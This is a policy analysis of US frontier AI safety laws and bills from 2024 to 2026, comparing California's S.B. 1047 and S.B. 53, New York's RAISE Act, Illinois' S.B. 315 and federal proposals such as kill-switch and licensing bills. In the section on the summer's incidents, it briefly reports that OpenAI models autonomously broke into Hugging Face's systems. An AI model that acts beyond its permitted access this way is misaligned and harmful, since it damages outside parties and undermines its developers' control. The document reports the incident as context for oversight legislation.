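Frontier safety bills concern disasters that have not happened, so their sponsors had no injured families who could testify at hearings. California's legislature still passed a demanding bill, S.B. 1047, in August 2024, by about three votes to one in each chamber. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. By July 2026, three states, including California, had frontier safety laws, but all three laws require much less of developers than S.B. 1047 would have.

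### What S.B. 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts.

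The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

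A developer's duties began before training. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. It also had to be able to shut the model down fully, by promptly stopping training and every copy or modified version under its control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol (the bill's term for a safety framework) describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down.

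Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. This ban and a general duty of reasonable care were the core of the bill, because a company could violate them even if it followed its own protocol.

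Several other provisions would have let the state check on developers. Independent auditors would have examined their compliance every year from 2026, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general. Developers would have had 72 hours to report incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would have protected employees and contractors from retaliation if they took concerns to the state. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

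The attorney general would have enforced these requirements, and the bill gave injured people no new right to sue. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders.

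### Amendments, votes and the veto

Legislators amended the bill five times between early June and late August 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. An early version set up a Frontier Model Division, a new state office that could charge fees. The final version replaced it with a nine-member board that included seats for the AI industry and open-source software developers. In August, partly in response to a letter from Anthropic, Wiener dropped criminal penalties for lying to the state and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. He also changed the required standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care", which judges already use in negligence cases.

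Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, supported it. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier safety. Google and Meta also opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. The duty of care extended to modified copies, so Meta and others who publish their models' weights worried that they might be held responsible for what strangers did with models they had released.

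Unlike other bills, which had the support of victims, this one had the support of experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for legislators, began with an open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned of risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction.

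The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, according to the committee's analysis. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry on the bill, lists the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Senate opposition grew as the bill got weaker, probably because the companies' campaign against it had grown too. The 48 Assembly votes were six short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

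Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to the bill's design. In a passage that CSIS quotes, he wrote that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill's strict standards applied even to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, and he criticized the lack of empirical analysis behind the bill.

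The size objection was probably not Newsom's main reason for vetoing S.B. 1047. Exactly a year later he signed S.B. 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If regulating only the largest models gives a false sense of security, S.B. 53 does too. The two bills differ far more in what they require of the companies they cover.

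The narrower AI bills that Newsom signed in 2024 support this interpretation. They included laws on sexual deepfakes, actors' digital likenesses and election deepfakes, though a federal judge later blocked two of the election laws. Most put no duty on AI developers, but one requires them to publish documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems. Newsom was evidently willing to make developers disclose information. S.B. 1047 would also have let the state challenge a company's decision to release a model, which he did not accept then or later.

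Others shared his view that the bill went far. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. The negotiators of the European Union's AI Act never seriously considered requiring a shutdown capability or imposing duties on companies that supply computing power.

### The expert report and S.B. 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI from a group of academics. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticized S.B. 1047. The report came out in June 2025 and focused mainly on transparency. It also recommended protecting whistle-blowers and having independent experts evaluate models, according to CSIS.

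Wiener had meanwhile introduced S.B. 53, which at first dealt only with whistle-blowers and a public computing cluster. Its sponsors were the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. In July 2025 he added duties for developers, including an outside audit. Legislators removed the audit before the final vote, although the governor's experts had spoken well of independent evaluation.

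The enacted law, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), mostly requires developers to write and publish documents. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it recognizes dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights and manages risks from using its own models internally. It must also publish a transparency report with each new model and send the state's emergency office a summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

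Under California's law, a developer that breaks its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the developer decides what the framework contains and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer with a weak framework can still comply.

Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53 shortly before the final votes. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The law grants a small part of OpenAI's request, since the state may let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule.

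S.B. 53's softer text won some votes in the Assembly, where 59 members voted in favor (FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*), compared with 48 for S.B. 1047. It made almost no difference in the Senate, which passed S.B. 53 by 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*) and had passed S.B. 1047 by 30 to 9. Both bills cleared the legislature comfortably, but Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 and signed S.B. 53. In his signing statement, he called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

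### New York's RAISE Act before and after the governor

New York's legislature had already passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act. Both chambers approved it on June 12, 2025, and its listed Senate sponsors included two Republicans. The version they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts S.B. 1047 would have allowed for a model costing $100 million.

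It also partly addressed Newsom's complaint about small models by covering any model made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) if the computing cost more than $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators added this provision after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable distilled model in January 2025.

According to Plural's *S 6953*, the legislature did not send the bill to Governor Hochul until December 9, which left almost six months for negotiation. She signed it ten days later on condition that legislators amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the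 amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amendments, in a bill from the New York State Senate (2026), replaced the original text with one close to California's. They removed the ban on risky releases and the clause on distilled models. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York kept or added a few provisions that California lacks. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements. Large developers must file a statement identifying their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

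Published accounts of New York's RAISE Act contradict one another. Neither the version that passed in June 2025 nor the amended law requires an audit, though an earlier draft did. The Springfield Business Journal reported that the state requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes an audit requirement that the state passed and then quietly removed. The amended law also has no section on whistle-blowers. The statute allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum as $1 million.

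The governor's influence is easier to separate from the legislature's in New York than in California, because the same New York legislators accepted a strict text and then, after Governor Hochul set conditions, a mild one. Seven months after signing the mild version, Hochul signed the law banning twelve chatbot features for minors, so she did not oppose strict rules on AI products in general. This comparison covers only one governor in an election year, but it is consistent with the idea that sympathy for children makes politicians accept duties they would otherwise soften.

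### Illinois and the return of the audit

Illinois legislators considered several frontier bills in 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have treated developers as compliant if they accepted European safety rules or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency, much as OpenAI had proposed in California. *HB4705* combined frontier safety with child protection for chatbots. The *AI Safety Measures Act* was an earlier attempt at the law that eventually passed, but the Senate sent it back to committee on May 22.

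That same day the Senate passed S.B. 315 by 52 to 5 (*Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*). The House approved it by 110 to 0 (Carahsoft, *Illinois SB 315*). Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law does not mention children's chatbots, so legislators did not need to add a more sympathetic cause to pass it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly follows California and New York. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer can require this to happen on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving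 it. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

Technology trade associations objected to the audit. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a committee in May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, arguing that no certified auditors or agreed methods existed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the 2028 start date leaves time to develop both, and that the requirement will encourage people to do so.

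OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, even though both belong to TechNet. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that the company still preferred federal rules, but matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could help set a national direction. OpenAI's position had changed considerably since it opposed S.B. 1047, as it also did on children's chatbots.

### The four texts compared

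The table uses S.B. 1047 as the legislature sent it to Newsom and the RAISE Act as amended in 2026.

| | S.B. 1047, California (vetoed) | S.B. 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | S.B. 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty; framework must describe any use of outside assessors | Same as S.B. 53 | Every year from 2028 |
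| Release | Banned if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed with a published report | Allowed with a published report and a disclosure statement on file | Same as New York |
| Liability | Attorney general can seek penalties, damages and court orders | Attorney general can seek fines | Attorney general can seek fines; no private suits | Same as New York |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
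| Whistle-blowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks | No provision | Protects employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York |

The table understates some of the differences. S.B. 1047 and the first RAISE Act both required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under the three enacted laws, such a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois restored the 72-hour reporting deadline, but for a narrower list of incidents than it once covered.

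The Illinois audit is also narrower than the one in S.B. 1047. An auditor under S.B. 1047 would have checked whether the developer had met the bill's safety duties, including taking reasonable care to prevent critical harm. An Illinois auditor will check whether the developer has published the required documents, told the truth in them and followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told the Springfield Business Journal that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something risky.

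Vague frameworks make the auditor's job even harder. The NYU center points out that some developers' frameworks contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which nobody can meaningfully audit. So TechNet had a valid concern about missing standards, but their absence is a bigger problem for the public than for the companies.

### Did the laws just copy what companies already did?

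One explanation for the change since 2024 is that frontier safety bills became law once they required what developers were already doing. Both the California law and the amended New York law include a finding that the major developers have already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. The legislatures justified acting anyway by saying that some companies disclose too little or do so inconsistently.

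CSIS compared six state bills and similarly found that the most demanding approaches failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. It also says that state bills usually lose their most controversial parts as they advance, and that the final text of S.B. 53 became a benchmark that other states moved toward.

But "existing practice" is an imprecise description of what survived. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies pledged, among other things, not to deploy models whose risks they considered unacceptable. A ban on unreasonably risky releases would have put that pledge into law, but none of the three statutes includes one. The pledge leaves each company to judge its own risks, whereas S.B. 1047 or the first version of the RAISE Act would have let the attorney general challenge that judgment in court.

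The enacted laws leave the decision to release a model with the company. Even in Illinois, the auditor can publish embarrassing findings but cannot stop a release. Anthropic decided in April 2026 to limit access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that choice and that another company might have chosen differently.

Turning existing practice into law still makes it harder for a company to drop a safety commitment quietly, because in most cases it will now have to explain the change in public. How much this helps depends on the quality of the commitments. CSIS cites an assessment by the group SaferAI in which the best-rated company scored 34% for risk management.

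### Does Illinois contradict the pattern?

The other interpretation is that bills did not have to keep getting lighter to pass. Illinois brought back the audit requirement, one of S.B. 1047's demanding duties, after California and New York had dropped it. The bill passed the Illinois House without a single vote against and became law despite trade associations' objections.

How much this counts against the CSIS finding depends on how demanding the audit is. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises companies affected by the law, told developers that had prepared for the other two states' laws to expect no significant new spending for more than a year (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, and every company subject to the audit has revenue of more than $500 million. An audit is a small burden compared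 with the risk of having to delay a flagship model.

I would therefore treat Illinois as a modest exception. S.B. 315 shows that a new duty can survive opposition from trade associations when the leading developers support it. The bill contained no shutdown requirement or ban on risky releases, so it does not show that legislators or governors would now accept either.

The CSIS finding is limited because it rests on a handful of bills and uses "failed" for different outcomes. Legislators in California and New York passed demanding bills, but California's governor vetoed one and New York's governor had the other rewritten. Less demanding bills are not guaranteed to pass either. Massachusetts' S. 2630 closely follows California's law, but it was still pending when CSIS published its comparison in August 2026. Michigan's H.B. 4668 was also pending. It would require outside audits and cover some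 cheaper models, but it would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS considered the Michigan bill far from approval and expected that it might lose its audit requirement too.

Lawmakers in other states may also feel less urgency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to a national compliance standard in practice. If that is right, the published Illinois audits will be useful to people in Michigan even if Michigan doesn't pass its bill.

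### Softer texts or later events

Weaker requirements explain most of what happened in California and New York. In California, the bill's author and the governor were the same in both years, and Senate support hardly moved. Between the two votes, however, the experts advising Newsom issued their report, and Congress dropped its proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The legislature cited the report, and testimony about advancing AI capabilities, among its reasons for passing S.B. 53. This gave Newsom some of the evidence he had asked for, though it concerned what models could do, not harm they had caused. In New York, the weaker requirements came directly from negotiations with the governor.

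Illinois needs a different explanation, because its bill was stricter than the other two and passed by wider margins. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said at the signing that the harms were not theoretical. He mentioned a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired, an attack on a municipal water utility that used AI, and Anthropic's decision about Mythos. Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

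These events may have persuaded legislators, but OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting the bill at the same time, and it is impossible to separate the two effects using one state's vote. Company support seems to me more important, because it left Republicans and business-minded Democrats with little reason to object. By then, the industry and safety advocates were also putting money into the campaigns of politicians who had taken sides on such bills.

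All four bills passed their legislatures without a named victim, so an AI bill does not need a sympathetic victim to pass. But victims may affect how strict a law is. Newsom signed both S.B. 53 and Adam's Law, but only Adam's Law requires independent audits and lets families sue over some violations. S.B. 53 requires large developers to assess risks, but each company sets the terms in its own framework. The two laws came a year apart, and OpenAI's position changed in between, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

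It is too early to say whether the frontier laws make anyone safer. Only California's was in force during 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois rules on frameworks and audits follow a year later. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish anonymous, aggregated summaries of critical safety incidents. The first may contain very little, because most of the incidents that developers must report are ones in which someone has already been hurt or killed.

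## Federal frontier bills and the fight over overriding state law

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing for advanced AI models in September 2023, months before Scott Wiener introduced S.B. 1047 in California. Their short framework would require companies building the most sophisticated general-purpose models to get a license from an independent oversight body. It would also let people sue over harms from AI and strictly limit AI products for children.

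Licensing had industry support at the time. According to CSIS, OpenAI was advocating it for powerful models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested it to Blumenthal's subcommittee that May. But the senators never turned the plan into a bill that a committee could vote on. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held private forums with executives and researchers that fall. The roadmap he published with three colleagues in May 2024 left it to the committees to draft any law.

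The next serious proposal, the U.S. Senate's *S. 5616* (2024), came too late to pass. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it on December 19, 2024, with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

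Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing program before releasing them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the two senators were counting on both parties still wanting action on the most dangerous AI, even as the White House warned that heavy regulation would help China. Their bill also went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted federal rules mainly to prevent a patchwork of state laws.

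### The ten-year moratorium

By then Congress had spent months on a plan to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws about AI models and systems, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate was handling that bill under a procedure that avoids the usual 60-vote threshold but allows only provisions that affect the budget. The Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to comply with it to receive federal broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

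Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had reason to object because her state has a large music industry and in 2024 had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from AI imitation. She was also a lead sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, which Congress had not passed. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, voices and likenesses.

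But the exemptions protected a state law only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics said companies would use that phrase to attack the laws on the list. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying the moratorium could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

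Senators disliked the idea less than that margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost, and some of his colleagues would probably have accepted the compromise two days earlier. But governors and attorneys general from both parties had also been lobbying against the ban, for reasons that went well beyond protecting children and singers, so it might have failed even without Blackburn.

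The list of exemptions is better evidence of what senators wanted to protect than the vote is. Cruz needed Blackburn's support, so he offered her exemptions for laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. Neither asked to exempt laws on catastrophic risk, although two such bills were close to becoming law. California's legislature was considering S.B. 53, and New York's had approved the RAISE Act on June 12. The dispute was about other subjects, but it removed a serious threat to what became the first two state frontier laws.

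Some people in the industry opposed the moratorium because of frontier risk. Biometric Update notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a ten-year ban "too blunt" and wanted Congress to require developers to disclose how they test powerful models and plan to reduce the risks. But his argument did not lead to an exemption.

### What the White House would leave to the states

House leaders considered adding a preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill in late 2025 but could not get enough votes. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list the problematic ones. States with such laws could also lose broadband and other grants under the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state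 AI regulations* (2026).

An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so this one also asked White House officials to draft a bill for Congress. The bill was not to preempt state laws on three subjects:

- "child safety protections"
- computing and data center infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permitting
- "State government procurement and use of AI"

The order's list did not include frontier safety laws, though officials could add other topics. A draft leaked in November had attacked California's new frontier law as based on speculation about catastrophe. The signed order instead singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

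These exemptions covered only the proposed federal bill, so they did not bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law. However, the White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations titled a "national policy framework". States would keep their general powers to protect children and consumers and to prevent fraud, along with control over zoning and their own use of AI. They would not be allowed to regulate AI development, which is what a frontier safety law does. The framework also advised Congress against creating a new federal body to regulate AI, so it would have removed the state frontier laws without replacing them with anything similar.

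Child safety was probably exempt more because appearing to endanger children was politically risky than because child safety laws fit existing state powers. Low cost to industry cannot explain the exemption, which covered even chatbot laws as strict as Connecticut's, while S.B. 53, a much milder law, could be overridden. The legal explanation is stronger. States have always policed fraud and harm to children, while a model trained in one state is sold in all of them, so a White House lawyer could draw the line there on legal grounds alone. But a chatbot is also built once and sold nationally.

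The order does not seem to have deterred many legislators. By mid-June, ABC News reported, the White House had given no sign that it would sue a state or withhold money, and states had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois frontier law, dismissed the threat, saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

### Mythos and the first House draft

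Federal policy began to change soon after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) writes that the change was most noticeable among senior Trump officials. They had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mostly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

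Around the start of June, the president signed an order asking some AI companies to give the government 30 days to review their frontier models before release, according to Mitchell in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Although compliance was voluntary, the order was a considerable step for an administration that had wanted no new regulator three months earlier.

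On June 4 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, nearly 300 pages long. Members of Congress circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. The act would have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, as in California.

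The draft went further than California on outside checks. CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers, and a violation could cost a developer $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would also protect whistle-blowers. Other parts dealt with matters far from frontier safety, such as mass layoffs caused by AI.

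In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years. The law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded that state laws on companion chatbots would be unaffected, because the draft did not cover laws of general application or rules that apply after a model is deployed. But the three state frontier laws could be preempted.

This looks like the same division the White House made, except that Obernolte and Trahan would have replaced the state frontier laws with federal duties, some of them stricter. A sponsor who preempts a law to replace it with a national version is not treating the subject as unimportant, so the draft is weaker evidence of what politicians would protect than the moratorium or the executive order.

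Few people liked the draft. NetChoice objected that audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause was so broad that the bill as written would do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group concerned with catastrophic risk, told Roll Call that states had "already enacted laws that do far more for Americans on issues like child safety."

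If DLA Piper is right, though, the draft would have left most of those child-safety laws in place and mainly threatened the frontier laws, which were closer to Steinhauser's own cause. He may have read the clause more broadly than the lawyers did, or he may have judged that members of Congress would care more about children.

### The summer's incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the hack as inadvertent and autonomous, meaning no person directed it. Sponsors of frontier bills, who had relied mostly on forecasts and laboratory tests, could now point to an outside company that an AI system had harmed.

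Members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills on July 23. One, the AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cited the Hugging Face incident. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it judged capable of catastrophic harm. None of the three state frontier laws includes a shutdown duty like the one in the failed S.B. 1047.

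The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, was a slimmer successor to the Great American AI Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses, and counted later modifications toward the total.

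The July version allowed the government to suspend the development or deployment of a dangerous model. It also narrowed the preemption. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, federal rules would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. Those three requirements make up most of the existing state frontier laws, so states would have found it hard to add to those laws.

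In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers, including chief executives and chief scientists, also pressed the government to act. They signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking it to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing the automated development of AI. Rep. Whitesides, a sponsor of a later House bill called the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, says the bill responds directly to the statement. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and build their successors on their own.

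### The attempt to legislate before the midterms

The Senate's main effort was a negotiation among Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Their planned bill would have required developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of some models, and companies could have challenged that decision in federal court. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, wrote that the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

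*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that, as of September 10, senators might introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week. Three days later, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he wrote that he was glad the biggest AI companies were clamoring for regulation, and he backed the idea of placing independent monitors inside them.

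Other senators had their own plans. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 15 that Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed the leaders to hold a vote on their bill. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a kill switch that the companies would control, not the government. Senators did not expect any of the three proposals to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

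Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably also in the outgoing Congress's last weeks after them. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut".

The House had the same scheduling trouble. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills on narrower harms were also waiting, including one with a fairly uncontroversial aim. That bill, listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), would ban using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud.

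Congress went into the midterms without passing a frontier law. Time was short, both parties were campaigning, and AI companies and their critics were spending heavily on the races. But Cruz and Klobuchar, who were working on frontier safety with the majority leader, had also been the lead sponsors of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed the Senate twice without objection. That bill could build on existing state laws. On frontier safety, the senators had published no text by mid-September and had not yet agreed on what a test should be or who should run it. This contrast favors the explanation that the deepfake bill passed because it fit existing law better. Cost also matters, since a blocked release could cost a developer far more than removing an image costs a platform.

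### An audit deadline without a statute

The executive branch moved faster. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, October). By early December, the group had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

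A year after ordering his lawyers to challenge state AI laws, Trump was asking developers for outside audits sooner than any state frontier law requires them. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. Congress has not written Trump's requirement into law, so the White House can drop it as easily as it announced it. No frontier statute sets out what the auditors must examine or what happens to a company that misses the deadline.

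The administration's change of direction counts against a simple version of the veto-holder explanation, in which a bill's fate depends on who holds the office, because Trump was president throughout. The evidence did change between March and October, first with Mythos and then with the summer's incidents, so the shift fits the documented-harm explanation. That explanation fits Congress's response less well, since the same events had led to many bills but no law.

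### The three bills of December 2026

Three frontier bills were under discussion at the start of December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation program for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues, who write the newsletter Transformer, compare the proposals.

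| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican | Democrat |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Models must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary can block release | Developer needs approval before every release |
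| Liability | No special regime reported | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties | No special regime reported |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

MONITOR revives the 2023 licensing idea. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. Their remark suggests that June's "voluntary" review had become harder to refuse.

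They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its liability rule would cover a case like the Hugging Face hack, where a model harms an outsider in a way its developer did not intend. The act would also let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of the work, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. No state frontier law has anything comparable. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

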